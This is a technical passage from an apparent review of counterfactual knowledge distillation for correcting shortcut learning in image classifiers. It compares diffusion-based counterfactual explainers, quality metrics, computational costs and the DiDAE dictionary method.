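The 2023 paper reports encouraging evidence for the measure. On the CelebA images with the brightness shift, feedback accuracy and accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation both rose, while validation accuracy fell. In an experiment on colorectal cancer tissue, where staining was the confounder, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as accuracy on unconfounded test data, but validation accuracy peaked in a different round.

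A high feedback accuracy doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. The score covers only the changes the explainer makes, so it would be misleadingly high if the explainer seldom altered the confounder. It also depends on the teacher's judgement being correct.

Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to decide how long to fine-tune the student. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where only one class has a rare group, the student they chose had the same AGA as the uncorrected student (75.4%) but lower accuracy on the worst group (36.2%, down from 42.1%).

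### How CFKD differs from ordinary distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Training minimises a loss

ℓ(f_S(x), f_T(x))

which measures how far the student's output f_S(x) is from the teacher's output f_T(x) on each training image x. Copying a teacher's outputs can mean copying its shortcuts too, but a student can also pick up a shortcut from a teacher that doesn't have it.

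Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, demonstrated this with photographs of five kinds of wading bird. They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of some training images, with a different digit for each kind of bird, so the digit revealed the class. In the test images, the digits were random. The teachers were large networks trained on ImageNet, and the digits barely affected them. The table shows the students' test accuracy in per cent for different shares of images with a digit.

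| Teacher and student | Method | No digits | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | Outputs only | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| | SubDistill | 93.6 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | Outputs only | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| | SubDistill | 96.8 | 92.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | Outputs only | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |
| | SubDistill | 96.4 | 92.1 | 58.3 |

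The teachers were at least 97% accurate throughout, compared with 20% for guessing. When every training image had a digit on it, students that copied only the teachers' outputs missed most of what the teachers could have taught them. A teacher that recognises a flamingo answers "flamingo" for every training image with the flamingo's digit, so a student can match those answers by reading the digit, and nothing in the training images shows that the teacher was using the bird.

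SubDistill also makes the student's internal activations match the parts of the teacher's activations that matter for the task. This helped a lot, although two of the three students still lost about 30 points or more when every training image had a digit. Chormai and colleagues chose one setting for each method using validation images with random digits, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would not have. The results may therefore somewhat overstate how well all the methods work.

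CFKD avoids this problem by querying the teacher on new images in which the confounder and the class no longer match. The teacher's answers reveal which feature it uses. CFKD is distillation only in a loose sense, since the student learns from images and labels and is not trained to match the teacher's outputs. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes a similar difference in DISCO, a method for text whose teacher mainly filters counterfactual data.

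CFKD would still fail if the teacher had the same shortcut as the student. Such a teacher would judge that the blond man is not blond and mark the image as a true counterfactual. If the method discards true counterfactuals, the shortcut would remain. Under the 2023 rule, the image would enter the training data with the label "not blond" and strengthen the shortcut.

### Earlier work on text

Researchers had already used counterfactual training examples for text. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to make positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. Most words in a review then appear under both labels, so words unrelated to the verdict become less predictive. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the rewritten ones, while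 those trained on both did well on both.

In CFKD's terminology, these rewritten reviews are true counterfactuals, because the causal feature and the label both change. CFKD mostly changes the confounder and keeps the label. Bender and colleagues (2025) add that the earlier methods for text edit a dataset without regard to the classifier, whereas CFKD targets the current student's weaknesses.

Later studies of text found less benefit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested the approach on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their models generalised no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary examples, and sometimes did worse. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. People tend to change only some of the features that determine the label, so a model can learn those and neglect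 the rest. The edits can also strengthen spurious correlations already in the data.

CFKD has a similar limit. A false counterfactual teaches the student to ignore whatever the explainer changed, but doesn't teach it to ignore a confounder that the explainer left unchanged. CFKD therefore needs an explainer that makes varied changes.

### Does CFKD really need no labels?

Bender and colleagues (2025) write that CFKD requires no confounder labels, and that their comparison put it at a disadvantage because the competing methods received perfect group labels. The first claim is correct for a human teacher. But CFKD still requires a judgement about the class of every counterfactual, and the teacher's knowledge replaces the information that group labels would have supplied. Two teachers could correct the same student in opposite ways. In the earlier example of circles and stars in two colours,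 a teacher who considered shape the causal feature would remove the student's reliance on colour, while one who considered colour causal would remove its reliance on shape.

The second claim is harder to accept because the main experiments used an oracle as the teacher. Delzer and Bender trained it on a version of the data with equal numbers of images from every group, which takes group labels to build. The oracle was therefore trained on a balanced sample of minority images, while DFR and the other methods had only eight training images in each minority group. CFKD then used the oracle's output on up to four new images for every original one, which may well provide more information than 1,000 group labels.

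In the 2023 experiments on CelebA, the oracle learned from a balanced collection of up to 36,000 images, half of them from groups that were minorities in the student's data. At full correlation, the student's data had no images from these groups. The oracle was 91% accurate on the balanced test set, and correction moved the students' accuracy towards that figure. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, because the extra data would normally be missing and a developer who had it should simply train the classifier on it.

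The oracle stands in for an expert, which is reasonable if an expert would judge the images about equally well. This is easy to believe for hair colour, because almost anyone can recognise a blond man, and whoever labelled the original photographs could also judge the counterfactuals. The question "Is this person still blond?" is also easier to ask than "Which feature is the confounder?", because nobody has to suspect that sex plays a role. For cancer in a generated tissue image, the assumption needs testing with pathologists, who would have to decide whether an edit had removed the signs of a tumour or only blurred them.

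A fairer comparison would give every method the same amount of expert help. DFR could receive extra minority images that take an expert as long to find and label as the counterfactuals take to judge. Another test could have the oracle label randomly generated images, which would show how much of the benefit comes from aiming the images at the student's mistakes.

### Vision-language models as teachers

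A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, might take over much of the expert's work. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues tested such models in a related role in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, using heatmaps instead of counterfactuals. Their method groups the regions that most influence a classifier into clusters and shows these to GPT-4o, together with the image, its label and a short human-written description of the class. GPT-4o judges whether each cluster is relevant, and further training penalises the classifier for sensitivity to the irrelevant ones.

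Koebler and colleagues used knee X-rays in which the shortcut was a hospital tag. They measured how often a cluster that the model marked as irrelevant contained part of the tag, and how much the correction improved the classifier's worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Improvement in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

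In a separate study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant clusters 88% of the time. The quality of the teacher matters, and a strong general model can recognise an obvious artefact such as a tag. But GPT-4o didn't have to judge the disease. Koebler and colleagues write that it could not identify which part of the knee was relevant, and was not meant to.

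A CFKD teacher would have to determine whether the class had changed, which is easy for hair colour but much harder for arthritis or cancer. But it could work with confounders such as staining, which cover the whole image and can't be separated from the tissue by a heatmap. The teacher model might also rely on shortcuts itself, as CLIP's response to logos suggests, so an expert would still need to check a sample of its decisions.

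## Why is gradient search for counterfactuals slow and unreliable?

CFKD can correct only the shortcuts that its counterfactual explainer reveals. Most of the explainers that researchers have tried with it use gradient search, which changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the student's score for the target class. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, write the usual objective as

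minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

where x is the original image, x′ the counterfactual, d a measure of the distance between them, f the student, y′ the target class and M the set of realistic images. In practice, a search usually minimises a sum such as

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

where the loss ℓ falls as the student becomes more confident in the target class, and λ sets the price of changing the image. This sum says nothing about realism, because no formula describes the set M. The explainer has to enforce realism in some other way.

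### Adversarial examples

A small calculation shows what happens if it doesn't. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score s = w · x + b directly from these numbers, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Now move every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by

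49,152 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.9

An image with a score of 1.5 therefore changes class, although nobody could see the difference. Such an image is an *adversarial example*.

Darkening a person's hair is a much larger change. If the hair covers a fifth of the image and each of its pixel values changes by 0.5, the edited image is about 57 times as far from the original in Euclidean distance as the adversarial one. A search for the smallest change will therefore produce the invisible noise instead. Deep networks, though not linear, also add up small contributions from many pixels. Zeid and Bender write that searches in pixel space tend to produce adversarial or unrealistic images.

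Adversarial examples don't help CFKD remove a shortcut, even when the teacher labels them correctly. Suppose the explainer adds invisible noise to a photograph of a blond woman, and the student then classifies her as not blond. The teacher marks the image as a false counterfactual, so it joins the training data. But the image is nearly identical to one already there, and it belongs to the same majority group. Retraining may teach the student to ignore this particular noise, but it leaves the link between sex and hair colour as strong as before.

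### How a diffusion model makes images

To keep the search among realistic images, recent explainers use a *diffusion model*, a neural network that generates images by removing noise. During training, the developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases. When it is 0.64, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the noisy image and learns to predict the noise in it.

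Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

When an image is very noisy, many different clean images could have produced it, and the model's estimate is a blurry average of them. To generate an image, the model therefore starts from pure noise and removes only a little at each step, often over hundreds of steps. Early steps determine the layout, and later ones add detail.

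The same process can clean up an edited image. Adding noise and then removing it preserves the main shapes but usually erases an invisible adversarial pattern, because the network has learned to restore things that occur in real images. An explainer can also run its search through this process, so that it considers only changes that survive.

### DiME, FastDiME and ACE

*DiME* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) adds noise to the original image once, then guides the denoising towards the target class. The classifier is unreliable on noisy images, so at every step DiME first fully denoises the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the resulting clean image, and uses it to shift the noisy one. The number of denoising operations therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. With 60 steps, it is 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830.

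*FastDiME*, by Weng and colleagues (2024), replaces each of these inner runs with the one-step estimate x̂₀, which reduces the 1,830 operations to about 60. It also uses a mask to restore the parts of the image that have barely changed. However, the classifier has to work from blurry estimates during the early steps, when the layout is not yet fixed.

*ACE* (2023), from the same group as *DiME*, starts each step from the current version of the counterfactual. It adds moderate noise, removes it, classifies the result, and differentiates through this chain. Penalties on the size of the change keep the counterfactual close to the original. At the end, the RePaint procedure resets regions that changed little to their original pixels and uses the diffusion model to blend the rest in.

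These methods make adversarial examples less likely but don't prevent them. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues tested them on a smile classifier that relied on a watermark. They checked each successful counterfactual on a second network trained separately to imitate the classifier. DiME changed the classifier's answer for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on the second network. The figures for FastDiME were 57.5% and 14.8%. ACE's changes worked on the second network more often (55.9%), but it changed the classifier's answer for only 34% of the images.

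The reason is that a classifier's score can be erratic even along a series of realistic images. Suppose a person's hair gets gradually lighter as t goes from 0 to 1, and the classifier's score for "blond" is

s(t) = t + 0.1 sin(100t)

The second term never changes the score by more than 0.1, so the overall trend is clear. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(100t), which varies between −9 and 11 and is negative for about 47% of all values of t. A search that follows the slope uphill will often start in the wrong direction, and it will stop at the nearest small peak, less than 0.07 away. If the starting image is close to the decision boundary, moving to that peak may change the answer without visibly changing the hair colour. Otherwise, the search gets stuck at the peak without changing the answer.

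### What SCE adds

*SCE*, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier. In the example above, averaging the slope over a full cycle of the sine wave would give exactly 1, the slope of the trend. Averaging a real network's gradients over many nearby images would take a lot of computation, so Bender and colleagues train a new network to imitate the student. To discourage abrupt changes in the score, they include blends of two images, softened labels and adversarial examples in the training data, and use activation functions with fewer sharp bends. SCE differentiates through this copy and the diffusion model, and stops once the original student's prediction changes.

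SCE also applies RePaint after every step. ACE applies it only at the end, when resetting part of the image can undo a change that the counterfactual depends on. To make a second counterfactual of the same image, SCE locks the features that the first one changed. If the first removed a bow tie, the second has to change something else, such as the hat.

On the Square dataset, the SCE paper tests each part by leaving it out. Gain here is based on accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation.

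| Version of SCE | Images with a changed answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 93.4% |
| Without locks | 98% | 89.9% |
| Without RePaint and the size penalty | 100% | 68.7% |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 2% | 0% |

Smoothing matters most, at least on this dataset. The locks add little, probably because Square has only one confounder to find.

The locks work largely by image region, so two features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour of a tissue sample and the shape of its cells, are hard to change one at a time. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) write that SCE has difficulty making more than two counterfactuals per image because it runs out of unlocked regions. They also call SCE incompatible with probes on foundation models, since its smoothing step has to train a new student from random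 weights. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 CFKD paper, in which Bender and colleagues name SCE as their explainer and report an improvement for a linear probe on UNI.

### Borrowing a generator

The explainers described so far need a diffusion model trained on the student's dataset. This takes extra work, and the generator learns from the same skewed images as the student. SCE-LITE-HQ instead uses Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for tissue images, both already trained on large collections.

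Both generators work on a compressed version of the image, z, which a decoder D turns back into pixels. SCE-LITE-HQ combines SCE's smoothed classifier f̂ with FastDiME's one-step estimate ẑ_t, and minimises

β ℓ(f̂(D(ẑ_t)), y′) + λ₁‖z_t − z₀‖₁ + λ₂‖z_t − z₀‖₂

The first term pushes the estimated clean image towards the target class, and the other two keep the noisy version z_t near the original z₀. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes image and noise along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, and predicts the direction v = ε − z₀. The estimated clean image is therefore ẑ_t = z_t − tv.

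SCE-LITE-HQ handles images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, its counterfactuals showed that a hair-colour classifier also responded to blue eyes, which FastDiME missed at a lower resolution. On Camelyon17, CFKD had a Gain of 47.9% with SCE-LITE-HQ and 22.2% with SCE. Zeid and Bender attribute the difference to the borrowed generator's more varied training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

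On CelebA-Blond, 44.4% of the successful changes found with the student's own gradient also worked on a second, smoothed network, compared with 86.7% of those found with the gradient of a smoothed copy. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the second network was trained in much the same way as the one that guided the search. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the student's own gradients over noisy copies of the image, provides better evidence. It reached 80.0% without a smoothed copy, so smoothing does seem to help.

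### Measuring quality

Researchers need a way to compare explainers without running a full correction each time. Bender and colleagues (2026) use several measures. Two of them depend on a second network that imitates the student but starts from different random weights:

Non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) = images where both networks change their answer / all images

Non-adversarial rate (NA) = images where both change their answer / images where the student does

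If an explainer changes the student's answer on 120 of 200 images, and the second network's answer also changes on 90 of those 120, the NAFR is 45% (90/200) and the NA is 75% (90/120). The idea is that noise tailored to one network's weights will rarely fool another.

The remaining measures use an oracle that assigns each image two numbers, one for the causal feature and one for the confounder. On CelebA-Blond, these measure how blond and how male the person looks. Δ is the change in the two numbers from the original image to the counterfactual.

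*Diversity* compares two counterfactuals of the same image:

Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

It is 0 if both change the image in the same way and 1 if one changes only the hair and the other only the sex.

*Sparsity* measures whether an edit changes one feature or both:

Sparsity = (√2 − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂) / (√2 − 1)

Here ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the two absolute changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the length of Δ. Sparsity is 1 when only one feature changes and 0 when both change equally. The SCE paper uses a different formula, so its sparsity figures aren't comparable with these.

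*Unbiasedness* measures whether the explainer changes the feature the student mostly relies on. Suppose that when the square and the background disagree, the student follows the background 90% of the time, but the background is the main change in only 45% of the counterfactuals. The ratio r is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The score is the smaller of r and 1/r, which is 50% here. Changing the background too often also lowers the score.

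Improving one measure can worsen another. If a student relies about equally on hair colour and sex, a sparse edit changes one and leaves the other pointing to the original class. The student's answer then changes only about half the time, which lowers the NAFR. Changing both features flips the answer more reliably, but the edit is no longer sparse.

Some measures also exclude the images on which an explainer fails. In the SCE paper, ACE changed the student's answer on 3.4% of the Square images. All of those changes passed the test on the second network, and their sparsity was 99.5%, yet CFKD gained nothing from them.

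A more serious problem is that all of these measures depend on the outputs of neural networks. Some meaningless patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern would score well on NAFR and NA, and if it also fooled the oracle, it could score well on diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness. Bender and colleagues (2026) believe this happened with SCE on CelebA-Blond, where SCE had an NAFR and an NA of 96.5%. In a random sample of 16 photographs, SCE often changed the student's prediction by adding mask-like shapes and textures to faces.

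The error can also go the other way. In Zeid and Bender's experiments on CelebA-Blond with a strengthened correlation, DiME had by far the lowest NA, at 19.5%, but the highest Gain, at 21.7%. Perhaps a few useful counterfactuals were enough to produce that Gain. Bender and colleagues (2026) give Gain the most weight because it measures accuracy on real images and the student learns nothing from a meaningless edit. But measuring Gain requires a complete round of correction, and the result also depends on the teacher and the dataset.

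### The choice of explainer inside CFKD

In the 2025 CFKD paper, Bender and colleagues ran the same correction with four explainers. Each dataset had 1,000 images and the usual 98% agreement between confounder and label. The table shows the student's AGA in per cent.

| Dataset | Original student | SCE | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 88.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
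| CelebA-Smiling | 51.4 | 79.6 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 55.3 |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets. ACE did just as well on CelebA-Smiling, where the confounder is a small watermark, but did not help on Square or Camelyon17, where the confounder covers most or all of the image. This fits the researchers' view that the older explainers are biased toward features that cover few pixels. ACE's penalties probably contribute, since they are large when an entire background changes.

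On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME lowered the student's accuracy to about chance. The paper doesn't explain why. The oracle teacher was trained on real tissue, so it may have mislabeled distorted images and added wrong labels to the training data.

SCE's result on Square is also the most stable across studies. Its Gain there was between 89% and 93% in this comparison, the SCE paper, Bender and Morik's workshop paper and the 2026 paper. The other explainers' results vary widely. The table's figures give FastDiME a Gain of about 76%, but the SCE paper reports −3% and Bender and Morik report 9%. DiME gained nothing in the table but averaged 69% over four runs in the 2026 paper. The table is therefore good evidence for SCE's performance on Square, but poor evidence for how the other three rank. Researchers from the group that developed SCE ran all of these comparisons, so an independent test would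 be valuable.

### The cost

The explainer has to search separately for each image, and what it finds for one doesn't shorten the search for the next. For K counterfactuals with up to T steps each, SCE needs up to K × T forward passes and as many backward passes through the diffusion model, plus more forward passes for RePaint. The backward passes also use a lot of memory, which limits how many images a GPU can process at once.

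Bender and colleagues (2026) measured the speed on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. They processed as many images at once as its memory could hold, then divided the number of images by the time taken. The last column of the table is calculated from these speeds.

| Explainer | Counterfactuals per second | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, ACE and SCE | 0.02 to 0.03 | 9 to 14 hours |
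| FastDiME, Square | 2.4 | 7 minutes |
| FastDiME, CelebA-Blond | 1.5 | 11 minutes |
| FastDiME, Camelyon17 | 0.43 | 39 minutes |

One round of CFKD in the 2026 paper uses 1,000 counterfactuals. At 0.02 counterfactuals per second, SCE would need about 56 hours to produce the 4,000 that Delzer and Bender made, far longer than any of their Group DRO runs took. DiDAE, which the 2026 paper introduces, avoids gradient search and makes about 48 counterfactuals per second on Square.

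A developer who corrects one classifier once can tolerate the delay. It is a bigger obstacle to research and to repeated rounds of correction, where the explainer has to start again with each new student. DiME, ACE and SCE took days of computing per run on CelebA-Blond and Camelyon17, so Bender and colleagues ran each of them only once on those datasets. On Square, where they could do four runs, ACE's average Gain was 38.8% with a standard deviation of 38.8 percentage points, so the result of a single run can be badly misleading.

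## How can counterfactuals be made without gradient search?

Gradient search computes a separate change for each image, even though many of the changes are alike, such as making someone's hair darker. A faster approach is to find the direction in an embedding space that corresponds to each kind of change once, then reuse it for any image. A program moves the image's embedding along that direction, and a generator turns the result back into an image.

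### Earlier methods

*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a generator that can make counterfactuals without gradient search. It represents an image with two codes. An encoder produces a semantic code of 512 numbers for the broad content, and running the denoising process backwards from the image gives a noise code for the remaining detail. Keeping the semantic code but replacing the noise code with random noise changed only small details, such as strands of hair. To edit a photograph, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise an attribute, such as smiling, from the semantic codes, then moved the photograph's semantic code in the direction of the classifier's weights.

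Moving along the weights of the student, or of a linear copy of it, produces a counterfactual in the same way, but changes everything the student relies on at once. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for sex (positive for a woman) and one for hair colour (positive for blond), and a student with a strong shortcut has the weights w = (2, 1). A blond woman at z = (1, 1) gets a score of 3. Moving along the weights until the score is −3 leads to (−1.4, −0.2), a man whose hair is between blond and dark. If the teacher decides that he is no longer blond, the image counts as a true counterfactual and CFKD discards it, even though the student's answer flipped mainly because the sex changed.

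In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) find a direction using a single photograph and only the classifier's outputs. They make many small random changes to the photograph's semantic code, decode the resulting images and record the classifier's score for each. They then train a small network to predict from the code both this score and how different the image looks, and use that network's gradient as the direction. With a step size chosen separately for each image, one direction changed a classifier's answer on 96% of faces for age and 97.5% for smiling. On chest X-rays, the success rate ranged from 75% to 91% across five findings.

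Other forerunners also avoid gradients through the classifier. TIME (2024) uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and needs no access to the classifier beyond its outputs, but Sobieski and Biecek point out that it also requires the classifier's training data. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can change an image's class by replacing the class information in the image's code. It works even when human annotators take the classifier's place. unCLIP (2022) combined a diffusion decoder with CLIP's frozen embeddings and could vary images or edit them according to a text, but it was not connected to a classifier.

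The diffusion autoencoder, as Bender and colleagues use it, produces one edit direction per classifier. In their October 2026 paper they say the same of TIME, Global Counterfactual Directions and LeapFactual, but this is inaccurate for at least the last two. In Global Counterfactual Directions, Sobieski and Biecek compute additional directions, perpendicular to each other, to obtain more varied counterfactuals. On the smile task, the best three of these flipped 91%, 78% and 73% of the answers. In LeapFactual, the direction of the edit depends on where an image's code lies. Bender and colleagues tested only the diffusion autoencoder, so its score of zero for diversity is little evidence about the other methods. None of the four starts from a set of directions that each stand for one concept.

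### The steps of DiDAE

The Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE) does start from such a set, which its developers call a dictionary. Bender and Morik presented a first version in a workshop paper in January 2026, and the October paper revises most of its parts. DiDAE makes a counterfactual in five steps:

1. A frozen foundation model computes the image's embedding z.
2. The dictionary expresses z as the average embedding plus a weighted sum of directions: z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … The coefficient c_k measures how strongly component k is present.
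3. An edit changes one coefficient from c_k to c′_k, which gives z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k.
4. An inversion finds the noise code from which the decoder would reproduce the original image.
5. The decoder generates a new image from this noise code and z′.

For several counterfactuals of the same image, DiDAE repeats only the edit and the decoding.

Preechakul and colleagues trained their encoder and decoder together. DiDAE keeps an existing encoder Φ fixed and trains only the decoder, by minimising

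E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, Φ(x)) − ε‖²

The diffusion model is trained as usual, except that the network ε_θ also receives the embedding of the clean image. If the student is a linear probe on the same encoder, the edit directly changes the embedding that the probe takes as input.

For any other student, such as a ResNet-18, DiDAE first approximates the difference between the student's scores for the two classes with a linear function, P(z) = w · z + b. The edits can therefore reveal only features that the frozen encoder represents. If a ResNet-18 relied on a fine scanner pattern missing from CLIP's embeddings, no direction in the dictionary would change that pattern.

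"Gradient-free" refers only to the work done for each image. Gradient descent still trains the decoder, the student and one of the three kinds of dictionary, and it retrains the student after the teacher's feedback. The largest decoder, for ordinary photographs, includes a network with 1.24 billion parameters that the developers trained for 46 passes through the data. They offer their decoders for photographs as downloads, so someone with a new classifier for such images doesn't have to repeat this training. In a field without an existing decoder, users must train one first. Bender and colleagues consider this effort comparable to that required for the older explainers, which also need a diffusion model for each dataset.

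### Three ways to build the dictionary

Let Z be a table with one row per training image, holding its embedding minus the average embedding.

*Orthogonal Procrustes* uses annotated concepts. A second table S has a column for each concept, such as "blond" and "male". The method looks for perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix Ω₁, whose coefficients match the annotations as closely as possible:

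minimise ‖ZΩ₁ − S‖² subject to Ω₁ᵀΩ₁ = I

A single matrix decomposition, ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ, gives the answer Ω₁ = UVᵀ. Here U and V have perpendicular columns and Σ is diagonal.

Requiring the directions to be perpendicular helps separate correlated concepts. In the earlier two-number embedding, z = (αc, βk), the confounder k agrees with the causal feature c in 98% of images. If the encoder represents both equally strongly (α = β), Procrustes still finds the two axes exactly. If the encoder represents the confounder twice as strongly (β = 2α), both directions are off by about 18 degrees, so editing one feature also slightly changes the other.

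*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) needs no annotations. It decomposes the embeddings themselves,

Z = UΣVᵀ

and uses the columns of V as directions. The first column is the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the next is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Nothing ensures that such a direction corresponds to a concept. In the example with α = β, the first direction would be (1, 1)/√2, which changes the causal feature and the confounder together. This is just the mixture that a teacher needs to have taken apart.

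SVD did better than that on Square. One of its first four directions changed the brightness of the square, another changed the brightness of the background, and the other two mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. But Square is an easy test, because its "foundation model" is a ResNet-18 that the researchers trained to predict exactly these four properties.

A *sparse autoencoder* can have more directions than the embedding has coordinates. It learns directions Ω and coefficients C together:

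minimise ‖Z − CΩᵀ‖² with at most K nonzero coefficients per image

The limit K forces the model to describe each image with a few directions from a large set. For photographs, the dictionary comes from other researchers and has 6,144 directions for CLIP embeddings of 768 numbers.

To test this type, Bender and colleagues made a dataset called Sparse Numbers, whose images each show a few of 1,000 three-digit numbers. The embedding has only 512 coordinates, so it can't give all the numbers mutually perpendicular directions. When the researchers set one coefficient to zero, the corresponding number disappeared from the image and the others stayed. But they kept only examples in which a second encoding confirmed that only the chosen coefficient had become inactive, so the examples show that clean edits are possible, but not how common they are.

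| Dictionary | What determines the directions | Labels needed to build it | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Agreement with annotated concepts | Concept labels for the training images | Square, CelebA-Blond |
| SVD | Amount of variation | None | Square |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short description of each image | None | Camelyon17, Sparse Numbers, NICO++, ImageNet |

The dictionaries and encoder used in the experiments weaken the claim that DiDAE avoids group labels. On CelebA-Blond, the dictionary for the main results has two directions, fitted to the labels for blond hair and recorded sex, which together are the group labels. On Square, even the version with SVD uses an encoder trained on the true brightness of the background. Of the three datasets in the comparison with other explainers, only Camelyon17 has a dictionary that someone could have built without knowing the confounder.

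### How far to move

The January version has two rules for changing a coefficient. *Reflection* reverses its sign, so c′_k = −c_k. Bender and Morik used this to see what a direction stands for, without involving a classifier. To explain a classifier, they used *exact boundary inversion*, which moves the embedding just far enough along v_k to reverse the score:

z′ = z − 2 (w · z)/(w · v_k) v_k

The October version instead records each coefficient's smallest and largest values among the validation images. It then moves the coefficient to whichever of the two brings the score closer to the decision boundary.

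The blond woman at z = (1, 1) shows the difference. The student's weights are again w = (2, 1), the average embedding is zero, and the dictionary's directions are the two axes, so the coefficients are the coordinates. Suppose both coefficients lie between −1.5 and 1.5 in the validation images.

| Rule | Change sex only | Score | Change hair only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
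| Exact inversion | (−2, 1) | −3 | (1, −5) | −3 |
| Limit of the observed range | (−1.5, 1) | −2 | (1, −1.5) | 0.5 |

Exact inversion reverses the score from 3 to −3 in both cases, but it needs a hair colour of −5, more than three times as far from zero as any real image in the example. A decoder has not been trained to produce images from such embeddings. The problem gets worse when the student hardly uses a feature. If the weight for hair were 0.1 instead of 1, exact inversion would move the hair coordinate to −41.

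Under the October rule, changing the person's sex still flips the answer, but changing the hair does not. This failure is informative, because it shows that no realistic change in hair colour alone would alter the student's decision about this woman. One can also predict it without decoding an image. The step that would land exactly on the boundary is

δ*_k = −P(z)/(w · v_k)

which is −1.5 for sex and −3 for hair. The observed range allows a step of −2.5 in either coordinate, so only the change of sex can cross the boundary.

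The researchers compared the October rule with fixed step sizes l on CelebA-Blond, using c′_k = (1 − l)c_k, where l = 2 is reflection. The images barely changed when l was 1 or below, and they no longer looked like real faces when l was 5 or above. In the table's example, moving to the limit is equivalent to l = 2.5, but an image that starts closer to the limit would move less.

The rule treats each coefficient separately, so the edited embedding can still combine ordinary values in an unusual way. CFKD depends on such combinations. If all the blond people in a dataset were women, a rule that allowed only familiar combinations would exclude images of blond men, which break the shortcut. A more serious weakness is that the rule uses the smallest and largest values, so a single odd validation image can stretch the range.

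With thousands of directions, a single coefficient often can't change enough to flip the model's answer. DiDAE can then change two at once, lowering one to its minimum and raising the other to its maximum. In the NICO++ task of telling crocodiles from lizards, changing one such pair replaces the rocks behind a lizard with grass.

### Keeping the rest of the image

Without a suitable noise code, the decoder would produce a new person with the requested hair colour instead of the same person with different hair. The January version finds the code by running the denoising process backwards in a fixed number of steps. Small errors in these steps add up, so the decoded image loses some fine detail.

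Most of the October experiments use a method that Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues published in 2024. It creates a series of noisy versions of the original image, x₁ to x_T, and calculates for each step the correction that the decoder would need to get from one version to the next:

n_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t)/σ_t

Here μ_t is the value the decoder predicts from x_t and the original embedding, and σ_t is the usual amount of noise in that step. Suppose the decoder predicts 0.50 for a pixel, the stored version has 0.53, and σ_t is 0.1. The correction is (0.53 − 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.3. If the edited embedding lowers the prediction to 0.40, applying the same correction gives 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.43. The pixel gets darker but keeps its 0.03 deviation from the prediction. With an unedited embedding, the procedure reproduces the original image almost perfectly.

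On CelebA-Blond, switching to this method raised the diversity of the counterfactuals from 52.5% to 75.8% in one run but slowed generation from about 17 to 14 per second. On Square, however, the share of flips that a second network confirmed fell from 90.3% to 79.8%.

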